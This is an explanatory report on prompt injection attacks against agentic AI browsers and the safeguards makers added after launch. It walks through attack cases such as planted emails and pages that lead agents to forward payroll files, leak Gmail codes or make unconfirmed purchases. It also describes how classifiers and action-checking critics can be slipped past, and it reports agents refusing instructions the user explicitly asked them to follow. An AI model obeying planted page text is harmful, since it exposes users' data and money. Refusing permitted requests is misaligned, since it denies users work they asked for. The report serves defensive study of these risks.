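# Security safeguards added to agentic AI browsers after launch, and how to judge whether they are battle-tested

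## How a web page can take control of a browser agent

An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension in which an AI model can navigate, click, type and submit on the user's behalf. Perplexity announced Comet in July 2025, Anthropic began piloting its extension Claude in Chrome (then called Claude for Chrome) in August, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October. The browser agent is the model together with the tools it can call. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the company's staff used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft email replies and file routine expense reports. The agent works in the user's own browser, usually in accounts the user is already logged in to.

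A browser agent receives its instructions as text, and it also reads text that strangers have put on the web. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text or images in content the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Security researchers also use the term for attacks typed directly into a chatbot, but here it means only the indirect kind, which arrives through pages, emails or files. Anthropic, in its safety guidance for Claude in Chrome, calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser. Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome have all gained defences against it since release.

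### Summarising a page and acting on it

Many browsers now include an assistant that can summarise a page or answer questions about it. A browser agent can also act for the user. *Agentic Browser Security*, written by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser maker Brave, illustrates the difference with two requests. One asks what a page says about flights to London, and the other tells the assistant to book a flight to London next Friday. If planted text corrupts the first assistant, the user gets a bad summary, but the second assistant can spend the user's money.

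Products fall at various points between these two. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven of them in January and February 2026. In the most restrictive designs, the browser passes the model limited information about the page in a fixed format. In most of the least restrictive, the agent operates the browser much as a person would. They put Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox on the more limited side, and Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude in Chrome on the more powerful and riskier side. They advise particular caution with Claude in Chrome because, as an extension, it can insert its own code into web pages.

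In an agentic browser, even a request for a summary may go to a model that also has tools for clicking and sending. The attack that Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated on Comet began with a click on a summarise button.

### One step of the agent

Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes the loop in which a browser agent works. The application sends the model the user's request, a screenshot of the current page, some settings and a description of the tool the model may use. The model sends back a suggested action. Ordinary software then carries out the action, captures the new state of the page and starts again.

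The actions are small. OpenAI's developer guide lists nine: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer, and take a screenshot. The model returns a click as a structured request with a pair of screen coordinates, which has no effect until the software performs it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the part of this cycle that repeats without further user input the "agent loop". The user may type one sentence at the start, and the loop may then run for dozens of steps whether or not the user is watching.

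Not every agent works from screenshots. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running one commercially, describes two alternatives. Software can send the model the page's underlying code, but this is long. A single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines. Software can instead send the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. The tree describes the same field in about two lines and gives it a reference number that the model can use when it asks to type there. Vardanyan favours combining the tree with a screenshot. The makers of consumer products do not always disclose which method they use, and Vardanyan could only infer from Atlas's behaviour that it relied on screenshots.

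Whether an agent reads a page's code or a screenshot affects where an attacker can hide instructions. Page code can contain text that human visitors don't see, such as white letters on a white background, comments in the code or invisible form fields. Anthropic's testers also tried hiding instructions in the page's web address and tab title. Screenshots eliminate only some of these hiding places. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported injections that reached Comet through the image itself.

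Two other features of the loop make an attack more dangerous. First, the agent keeps a history of the user's instructions, its observations and its own responses, and this history goes back into the model at later steps. Second, the agent acts within the user's logged-in session. A website recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to each request. The browser attaches the same cookie when the agent clicks, so the mail provider or bank receives what looks like an ordinary request from its customer.

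### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model produces each action from a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words or images that a language model processes. That sequence contains both the user's request and the page, including anything an attacker put on it. The developer can label the parts, for instance by wrapping the page in markers and adding a warning that nothing inside them counts as an instruction. But the markers and the warning are also tokens in that sequence, and although training makes the model likely to follow them, its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

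The same problem arose earlier in computer security, most famously as SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the product search box. A visitor can type characters that close off the product name and begin a new command. The database then runs that command, which may give the visitor the customer list. Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program first sends the command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command and fixes its structure. The program then fills in the blank, and the database can treat the visitor's text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

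The cure works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can identify exactly where a command ends and a value begins. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such boundary, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably gave current models a usable separation between instructions and data.

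On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against relying on the comparison. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that experienced web security people assumed the two problems were alike. He thought this assumption dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, but inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". He concluded that prompt injection may well never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he added, it may not be a good use for a language model.

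David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Academic work on agentic browsers has also adopted the term, according to the literature survey in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026). David C considers language models "inherently confusable", whereas engineers can repair a classical confused deputy.

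He bases this argument on how the models work and hedges it with "may never", offering no proof that a future design could not do better. Narisetty and colleagues class prompt injection with SQL injection because both confuse commands with data, but they agree that the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. The disagreement is mostly about what readers will take from the comparison. The companies that sell these products have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and they say much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says it is unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team, calls the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable" because it takes in untrusted pages.

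Models refuse many planted instructions, and training can make them refuse more. But refusal is probabilistic, and its likelihood varies with the wording, which the attacker chooses.

### Carrying data between websites

Browser designers have long assumed that some of the pages a person visits will be hostile. A browser's main protection is the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another website's data. If a user has a bank open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, code on the attacker's page cannot read the bank balance.

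An origin has three parts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

where the scheme is http or https, the host is the site's name and the port is a number that identifies the connection. When a script on one page asks for data that belongs to another, the browser compares the two origins and allows access only if all three parts match. Two pages in the same folder of a site pass. Switch one of them from http to https, or drop the "www" from its name, and the check fails.

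The policy restricts scripts but not people, who can copy a figure from their bank's site and paste it into a message. A browser agent is software, but it reads the screen and types as a person would, so the policy does not apply to it. Its makers cannot simply keep it on one site, because some tasks require moving data between origins. In Parker's example, a user wants the ingredients from a recipe on one site added to a shopping cart on another.

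Wang and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can exploit this. They built imitations of ten kinds of websites that hold private information, such as banking, email and insurance, and five kinds where a leak would do damage, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent did a harmless task on a private page, then moved to a second page where the researchers had planted instructions to write down what it had just seen. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote out exactly the data the planted text asked for. Comet leaked with each of the three models they ran in it. Summing the paper's results table gives leaks in about two-thirds of Atlas's 150 runs. The researchers had to operate both products by hand and did only three runs for each pair of sites, so the figure for any one pair is unreliable, and the pages were synthetic. But when they removed the planted text, the agent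 carried no data across in this sequence of visits, so the injection caused the transfer.

The two sites can also appear on the same page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a page that displayed a second site inside a frame, as many pages display adverts. They planted instructions for the agent to include the framed content in any summary of the page and to enter the summary in a form, which then automatically sent it to the attacker. The full attack worked against Atlas in agent mode. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for such an attack if an injection succeeded. A site can block this route by refusing to appear in other sites' frames, but they conclude more broadly that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

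### An example: the poisoned inbox

The case below is invented, but companies have produced similar ones in their own tests. Before Anthropic added new defences, its testers sent an email that posed as an employer's request to tidy the mailbox, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

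Suppose an office manager asks her browser agent to summarise the morning's unread mail. She is also logged in to her bank and her company's payroll site. One of the messages looks like a supplier's newsletter, but partway down it contains instructions for AI assistants to find last month's payroll file in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address.

1. She types her request, and the agent starts with whatever access the browser gives it. A safeguard could cut that access down before anything else happens. This job needs the mail site, and it needs only to read.
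2. The browser collects the contents of the inbox for the model. Software could scan them for planted instructions at this point and hold the newsletter back.
3. The model takes in the request and the newsletter together. If its training holds, it carries on summarising. Here it fails, and the model proposes a search for the payroll file.
4. The software receives that proposal and has not yet acted on it. A separate check could compare the search with what the user asked for. The check might well let it through, because looking up an older message is a plausible part of summarising new ones.
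5. The agent opens a forwarding window and enters the outside address. A rule that allowed only reading for this task would stop it here, however persuasive the newsletter was.
6. The agent moves to click "send". The browser could pause and ask her to confirm, which helps if the request shows the recipient and the attachment, and if she looks at them.
7. The message goes out. A log may tell her company what happened, but it will not bring the file back.

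The steps all took place on one website, so the same-origin policy did not block them. The attacker needed only her email address and did not break into her browser or her mail provider.

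## What was in place at launch, what came later, and why

Judging by the public record, Comet's maker largely released the browser first and added protections afterwards. Atlas and Claude in Chrome had several safeguards at release and gained important ones later. Google published the security design for Chrome's agent seven weeks before the first customers could use it.

### How each product reached its users

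Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025. PPC Land's *Perplexity launches Comet AI browser for $200 Max subscribers* reports that it went first to people on the company's most expensive plan and some people on a waiting list. On 2 October, Perplexity made it free for anyone to download. PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout* reports that the company claimed millions had joined the waiting list by then.

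Anthropic released its browser extension in smaller steps. Its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) date the launch to 26 August, when 1,000 Max plan subscribers received the extension. Access expanded to 10,000 people on 16 September, the rest of the waiting list on 29 September, all Max subscribers on 24 November and every paid plan on 18 December.

OpenAI released Atlas worldwide on Mac on 21 October 2025, for free and paying users (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Agent mode, which clicks and types, was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

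Gemini was in Chrome as an assistant before it could act there. *Google details security measures for Chrome’s agentic features* (Mehta, 2025) reports that Google previewed the agentic features in September 2025 and, on 8 December, still planned to roll them out in the coming months. Parker's description of their security design appeared the same day. Google's *The new era of browsing* then introduced "auto browse", which carries out multi-step tasks, for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026) dates that announcement to 28 January 2026.

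Comet's safeguards are less well documented than those of the other three browsers. Johnivan (2025), in *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’*, presented Comet as a browser built on privacy, which is different from resisting prompt injection. The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their documentation, found no AI safety or trust framework for Comet. However, Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser in April 2025. Trail of Bits published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), seven months after the launch.

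Secondary reports describe the safeguards Perplexity added to Comet. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) describes a new permission system that required Comet to ask before it clicked links, filled in forms or extracted data, though the answer applied for the rest of the task. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* also lists confirmation of logins and purchases, and a visible record of the agent's steps. Perplexity also built BrowseSafe, which AINews' *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents* describes as a model trained to spot malicious instructions in web pages.

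| Product and release date | Safeguards documented at release | Added later | What prompted the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 9 July 2025 | Little on prompt injection; launch coverage stressed privacy | July–August 2025: changes to block an attack on the summarise function | A report from Brave on 25 July |
| | | November 2025: permission before acting on pages; confirmation of logins and purchases; visible record of steps | Perplexity's chief executive cited transparency; ICAI cited security concerns |
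| | | By December 2025: BrowseSafe | Perplexity cited the risk of prompt injection in agentic browsers |
| Claude in Chrome, 26 August 2025 | Permissions for each site; confirmation of high-risk actions; blocked categories of site; instructions on handling sensitive data; classifiers under test | November 2025: a model with more training against injections; better classifiers | Anthropic had said it needed stronger defences before wider release |
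| | | December 2025: lists of allowed and blocked sites for administrators | Extension to Team and Enterprise plans |
| | | 2026: a classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request | A wish to let the agent act with fewer approvals |
| ChatGPT Atlas, 21 October 2025 | Red-teaming; training; attack detection; logged-out mode; a pause on sensitive sites if the user stops watching; no downloads, extensions or running of code | December 2025: a retrained model and stronger safeguards around it | A new class of attacks that OpenAI found internally |
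| Auto browse in Chrome, 28 January 2026 | Design published on 8 December 2025: a second model to check actions; limits on which sites the agent can use; confirmations; scanning of pages | Planned: a separate list of sites the agent may only read, and further tuning | Parker wanted to see how the limits affected users' real tasks |

### What the first versions already had

According to OpenAI's launch post, the agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, install extensions or reach other applications on the computer. Users could also run it logged out, without access to their accounts. OpenAI reported thousands of hours of red-teaming and warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reports that users saw a similar warning in agent mode.

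Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave more detail a day later. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to a July document about an earlier agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reproduced much of Stuckey's reply. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions and had added systems to detect and block attacks. He still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to put significant time and resources into exploiting it. He recommended letting the agent use logged-in accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

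An announced safeguard may not work as its maker describes. Atlas's "Watch Mode" was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked away. Willison tried it on GitHub and on an online bank, and both times the agent carried on after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick trial, and OpenAI had promised the pause only on "specific" sensitive sites, though its launch post gave financial institutions as the example.

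Anthropic was the most open of the four about its security at launch. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reported attack success rates from before and after Anthropic added its first defences, and stated that some vulnerabilities still had to be fixed before general release. The pilot version asked the user before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data, and it could not use financial sites.

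Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also appeared early, in June 2025, before Chrome had an agent. Even so, the first version of that agent lacked part of the December design, which has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also act. Parker disclosed that Google began with a simpler version that had only the second list.

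Whether a safeguard came late also depends on which release you count from. Claude in Chrome's better classifiers came three months after the pilot began, but before subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan could use the extension. Comet's permission prompts came four months after its first release and six weeks after Perplexity made it available to everyone worldwide. Both companies added protection after launch, but Perplexity had exposed far more people by the time it did.

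### No complete defence to wait for

Stuckey's statement suggests one reason why safeguards kept arriving. If nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely, makers can only release browsers with incomplete defences and keep adding to them. In its post two months after the Atlas launch, OpenAI doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection, compared it with scams and social engineering, and expected to be working on it for years. Anthropic also wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent was immune.

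Independent experts agree that prompt injection is unsolved. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, argues that there are infinitely many such attacks and no way to block them as a class with current language models. He thinks a solution will need new fundamental research. His agreement is useful evidence because he is a critic of these products and has no reason to make excuses for their makers.

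But this explains some of the late safeguards much better than others. OpenAI's December update depended on research, since the company had to build and train an automated attacker before it could train the agent against the attacks it found. Asking the user before a purchase requires no new research. Claude in Chrome did so in August 2025, and that month Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers always ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Reports of Comet's new permission system date from November.

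A company that knows a problem is unsolved can still decide not to ship. Willison noted that people had been discussing prompt injection for three years by the time Atlas came out. On the day Anthropic announced its pilot, he repeated his prediction from two days earlier that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. He did credit Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. He applies the standard of ordinary web security, where stopping 99% of attacks counts as failure because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

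Stuckey answered that technology, society and defences have to develop together, as they did with computer viruses in the early 2000s. Willison doubted the comparison. He thought the average computer user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that the fight has gone much better on mobile platforms, which tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, the history of viruses supports building limits into the product rather than asking users to be careful. Some of Atlas's launch safeguards were limits of this kind, and Willison called the logged-out mode "very smart", but he objected to leaving users to decide when the logged-in mode was safe.

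### What outsiders found, and what insiders already knew

Anthropic gave a different reason for releasing an unfinished product, arguing that internal testing cannot reproduce everything people ask for, the sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice. Comet's first months offer some support for this. Brave's researchers found their attack 16 days after the launch, while comparing other companies' agents with the one they were developing. On 6 October, four days after the free release, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reported that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. The disclosure also led Perplexity to reassess the problem and classify it as more serious than before.

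The April audit makes this explanation much weaker for Comet. Before the launch, Trail of Bits found four techniques for injecting instructions and used them to build five working exploits. In each exploit, a user asked for a summary of a web page, and the user's Gmail messages were sent to an attacker's server. Brave's attack in July used different planted instructions, but it also began with a request for a summary and read the user's Gmail, this time to steal a login code. By then, Perplexity had known for months that an attacker could steal from a user's mailbox when the user asked for a summary of a malicious page.

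Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. That may well be true of the five exploits, but Brave's result shows that a very similar attack still worked.

One finding from the audit does support the case for wider testing. An exploit that used a fake system warning contained several accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. That would have been hard to predict, and the more people try a product, the more often someone will find such quirks.

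Yet a company can have many people try to break its agent without releasing it to the public. It can hire several firms like Trail of Bits, or pay rewards to anyone who finds a fault during a small preview. Before auto browse rolled out, Parker announced that Google would pay up to $20,000 for serious breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. Software can also do part of the searching. OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The attacker had access to the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. So the attacks behind the December update did not come from the public, although OpenAI found them only after launch.

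### Pressure from competitors

Within about three and a half months, three companies released agentic browsers and a fourth previewed one. PPC Land described Comet as a challenge to Google's dominance of search and browsing. It also reported that Perplexity, when announcing Comet's free release, said it could not send out invitations fast enough to meet demand. On the day Atlas came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted to bring it to Windows and mobile users "as quickly as we can", according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).

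These remarks show that the companies wanted to grow quickly, but in them no company admits to leaving out a safeguard to keep up. Altman was talking about other operating systems, which Atlas never reached. Anthropic did write in August 2025 that other companies' agents were already emerging and that this made its safety work "especially urgent", though that statement also serves as a reason for entering the market.

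Google's timing is some evidence that companies were not simply racing to launch. Google had the most widely used browser to defend, yet it waited about four months after previewing the agent to offer it to subscribers. Perplexity's dates look more like a rush. It made Comet free to everyone six weeks after Brave published its attack, and took another six weeks to add the permission prompts. But a company that believed its patches had worked might have kept to the same timetable. Competition probably affected these decisions, as it does most product launches, but that is an inference from the dates.

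LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* quotes a 14 November post in which Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, described the permission requests and visible record of steps added that month as simple ways to improve transparency. He did not mention attacks. ICAI's article presented the same features as a response to growing concern about security. Both explanations could be true, and the timing fits ICAI's, since Brave and ActiveFence had published attacks on Comet in the preceding months.

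### Previews as a way of finding faults

Anthropic was the only one of the four to clearly present a limited release as a safety measure. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose computers were not set up for safety-critical or otherwise sensitive work. It told them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. It planned to use what it learned to refine its classifiers and models, and to expand access as the defences improved. In November, it said its improvements since the preview had informed the decision to give the extension to all Max subscribers.

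It is harder to tell how much the volunteers contributed. The November post credits the improvement to training, better classifiers and expert red-teaming, and it gives no example of an attack that a pilot user ran into. A later announcement, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, lists "real-world monitoring" as one of three sources for the library of attacks it uses in training, along with automated attackers and external red-teamers. So real use did supply some attacks, but Anthropic has not said how many, or whether the other two sources would have found them anyway.

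The product also changed during the pilot. According to Anthropic's release notes, in September the extension became able to keep working after the user switched tabs, and then to work across several tabs at once. In November it gained scheduled tasks and an option to approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out without asking again. The version released to all Max subscribers was better defended than the one the first 1,000 users tried, but it could also do more while nobody was watching, and there had been little chance to find faults in the newest features during the pilot.

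Comet's restricted access and the "preview" label on Atlas's agent mode had purposes other than safety. Comet's early users were mostly people willing to pay $200 a month, and PPC Land linked the waiting list to demand rather than safety. OpenAI called agent mode a preview but gave it to paying customers around the world on the first day. In its launch post, OpenAI explained the label by saying that the agent might make mistakes on complex tasks and that the company was working on its speed and reliability.

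### Defend first or release in stages

Brave took the strictest position. Chaikin and Sahib concluded that browser makers must have robust defences before they deploy agents with powerful abilities on the web. Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing its own agent, so it stood to gain if the rule slowed its rivals. But the argument for the rule does not depend on who makes it. When a safeguard is missing, users bear the loss. Most of them can't judge the risk, and a later fix can't undo the theft of their emails.

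If "robust" means that no attack gets through, the rule forbids these products for the foreseeable future. Willison would accept that, but Brave evidently did not intend it, given its own plans. Chaikin and Sahib's specific proposals were more modest. They wanted browsers to ask the user before sensitive actions, keep the user's request separate from page content, check each proposed action against that request, and isolate agentic browsing so that users could not enter it by accident. They said these measures could have prevented the attack on Comet, but published no test of them. Still, a company could build a first version of each before it had any customers.

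The argument for releasing in stages is that a company cannot learn some things before launch. Parker wrote that it was hard to get the balance right the first time without seeing how the limits affected real tasks. Blocking too many sites keeps the browser from running the errands people want, while blocking too few leaves them unprotected.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company can launch with confirmations, blocked categories of site and a logged-out mode, then adjust its classifiers and site limits as it watches a small group of informed volunteers use the agent. Anthropic's pilot came fairly close to this, and so did Google's rollout, except that Google's lacked the read-only list. Neither position justifies an open, worldwide release of an agent that doesn't yet ask users for permission before it logs in or buys something.

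Designing safeguards before launch doesn't guarantee protection. Google had published a design meant to hide unrelated frames from the model, but when Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined Chrome with Gemini around the time auto browse appeared, the browser still met the conditions for their framed-page attack.

### Where the products stand now

OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, after announcing in March that it would combine the browser with the ChatGPT desktop application and Codex, its coding agent, in a single desktop application. The tests of Atlas by Wang and colleagues and by Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore do not directly assess the product that OpenAI now offers, and the safeguards that OpenAI documented for Atlas may not have carried over unchanged.

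Comet is still available, and Perplexity released an Android version in November 2025 and an iPhone version in March 2026. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, wrote in a December summary of Perplexity's defences that Comet asks users to confirm sensitive actions and warns them when it detects something suspicious. Auto browse has spread from its first American subscribers to workplaces, and Google Cloud now describes employees using it in Chrome Enterprise, the version of the browser that companies manage for their staff.

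Claude in Chrome is out of its trial period and available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that conversations in the extension are now sessions of Cowork, the company's agent for longer tasks, and that users can continue them in Anthropic's other applications. On Enterprise plans, the extension stays off until an administrator turns it on.

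The extension's approval process has also changed. In the 2025 pilot, users had to opt in to an experimental mode to let the agent work without regular approvals. Now a classifier compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the extension by default approves those it considers safe. Users who want to approve each action themselves must switch this off. The agent still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic says the newer defences gave it the confidence to make the general release. But for many routine actions, the classifier's check has replaced the user's approval, so an attack that manipulates the agent and gets past the classifier may meet no further check.

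## The kinds of safeguard and what each can guarantee

Safeguards for agentic browsers differ mainly in whether an AI model or ordinary software enforces them. Model-level safeguards depend on an AI model recognising or resisting an attack, and the right wording can make a model ignore its instructions. System-level safeguards are rules that software enforces outside the model, such as a list of sites the agent may use. Software that compares a web address with that list gives the same result whatever text the page contains.

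Many products combine strict enforcement with a model's judgment. A browser may strictly enforce a list of sites but let a model decide which sites go on it, so the protection is only as reliable as the model's choices.

### Training the model to resist attacks

In adversarial training, a developer finds attacks that work, trains the model to ignore them and releases the new version. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply.

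OpenAI automated the search for attacks as well. The loop behind its December 2025 update to Atlas works like this:

1. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker learns from its successes and failures at making a browser agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or moving money.
2. While it is still working out an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the target agent as if it had come across the planted text, and returns a trace, which is a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
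3. The attacker uses the trace to revise the draft and runs the simulation again. It repeats this several times before it commits to a final attack.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that the current agent falls for.
5. OpenAI releases the retrained agent as a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model. By the time it described the method, it had already sent one such checkpoint to all Atlas users.

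The trace matters because "failed" alone would not show the attacker whether the agent overlooked the planted text, recognised it or gave up halfway. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because an attack on an agent may take many steps, and nobody knows until the end whether it has worked. Most earlier automated red-teaming got a model to produce a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. OpenAI says its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The traces also show where monitoring, safety instructions and system-level safeguards need work, and the company can feed attacks it sees in real use into the same loop.

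Training takes effect when the model reads the page and chooses its next action, without extra software or interruptions to the user. It fails when an attack differs enough from those in training. OpenAI acknowledges that prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", and its post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new checkpoint helped. Narisetty and colleagues describe several trained defences that looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

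A model can also learn to refuse too much. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked agents to follow the instructions on a test page, Claude in Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused. One replied that it could not follow instructions embedded in web content, even though the user had asked it to. An agent could refuse a request to follow an online installation guide for the same reason.

### Screening pages with a classifier

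A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here pages with and without an injection. Perplexity's BrowseSafe does this in stages, according to The Decoder. It treats all content from Comet's web tools as untrusted. A fast classifier checks this content, and if the result is uncertain, a larger reasoning model checks it again. Perplexity then uses the borderline cases to retrain the system.

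The classifier is a modified version of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In a post reproduced by The New Indian, Srinivas said it could scan a page's raw code before the user had asked Comet for anything. Perplexity's *BrowseSafe*, the documentation released with the model, describes the checks as asynchronous, meaning they run alongside the agent's other work. Parker describes a similar arrangement in Chrome, where a classifier examines each page while the main model plans, and the browser blocks actions based on content the classifier has flagged. Both arrangements reduce the user's wait, but the classifier has to finish its check before the agent acts.

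Perplexity reports an F1 score of 90.4% for BrowseSafe on its own test set. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection, with recall R, the share of injected pages that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

So 90.4% is not the chance of stopping an attack. It is also a poor guide to ordinary browsing, where clean pages vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Clean pages contain a lot of text that looks like instructions, such as button labels and help messages. Perplexity found that three harmless passages of this kind cut detection accuracy from 90% to 81%.

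*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, tackled this problem by training on pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain the injection. Most of the 38,675 pairs were built around injections that a deployed browser agent had met on live websites. The new text detector is far smaller than BrowseSafe. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when it read their HTML and 7.40% when it read the accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page. The accuracy figures imply that it missed about 2% of injected pages in HTML and about 8% in the accessibility tree. GPT-5.5, prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean pages.

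At those rates, an agent that reads 1,000 clean pages would trigger about 14 false alarms from the HTML and 74 from the simplified text. If each alarm stopped a task, users would notice the interruptions. The way the researchers collected their pages suggests that false alarms are also a problem in practice. A classifier on the deployed agent flagged about 603,000 pages in just over a year. The researchers pooled these with other suspicious pages, removed duplicates and had three large models vote on whether each page contained a working attempt to redirect the agent. Only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, roughly nine in ten of the pages it flagged were either removed as duplicates or rejected by the vote. A page needed four of six votes to pass, a strict threshold that may have excluded some real attacks.

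Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one, yet follow the same injection while carrying out a task. That is a good reason to run a separate classifier, and a reason not to treat a model's detection score as a measure of how well it resists attacks when acting as the agent.

### Checking the action against the request

A safeguard can check the agent's proposed actions rather than the page. Parker's design for Chrome includes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the main model proposes. The critic receives a description of the action and checks whether it serves the user's goal. If it does not, the critic blocks the action and has the main model plan again. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user.

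The critic receives no unfiltered web content, so an attacker cannot address instructions to it directly. Its check also doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so even a clever new injection fails if it leads to an action plainly unrelated to the request. The classifier that now approves routine actions in Claude in Chrome makes a similar comparison between action and request.

The critic can approve a harmful action that looks relevant, such as the search for the payroll file in the poisoned inbox. A page may also influence the critic indirectly, because the model that writes the proposal has read the page. Parker says only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". Because the critic sees less than that model, it will sometimes veto a step that makes sense given what is on the page. This safeguard relies on a model's judgement, so it makes harmful actions less likely but cannot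 rule any of them out.

### Asking the user to confirm

Confirmation prompts appear just before an action takes effect, and their reliability depends partly on what triggers them. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and asks the user to confirm before the agent opens one. It also asks before using a password from Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Ordinary software can enforce both rules. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause". These prompts depend on recognising that a click is consequential, and that recognition can fail.

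*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

When the prompt does appear, the safeguard depends on the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people do not reliably notice warnings or act on them, and that frequent requests make them less attentive. OpenAI advises users to check both the action and the information the agent is about to share, which they can do only if the prompt shows both.

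Besides annoying users, each added confirmation prompt makes the agent less useful for the jobs people want to hand over, and may make users less careful with the next prompt. A prompt that software always enforces guarantees that the agent can't take the action without asking the user, but not that the user will say no.

### Limiting sites, accounts and tools

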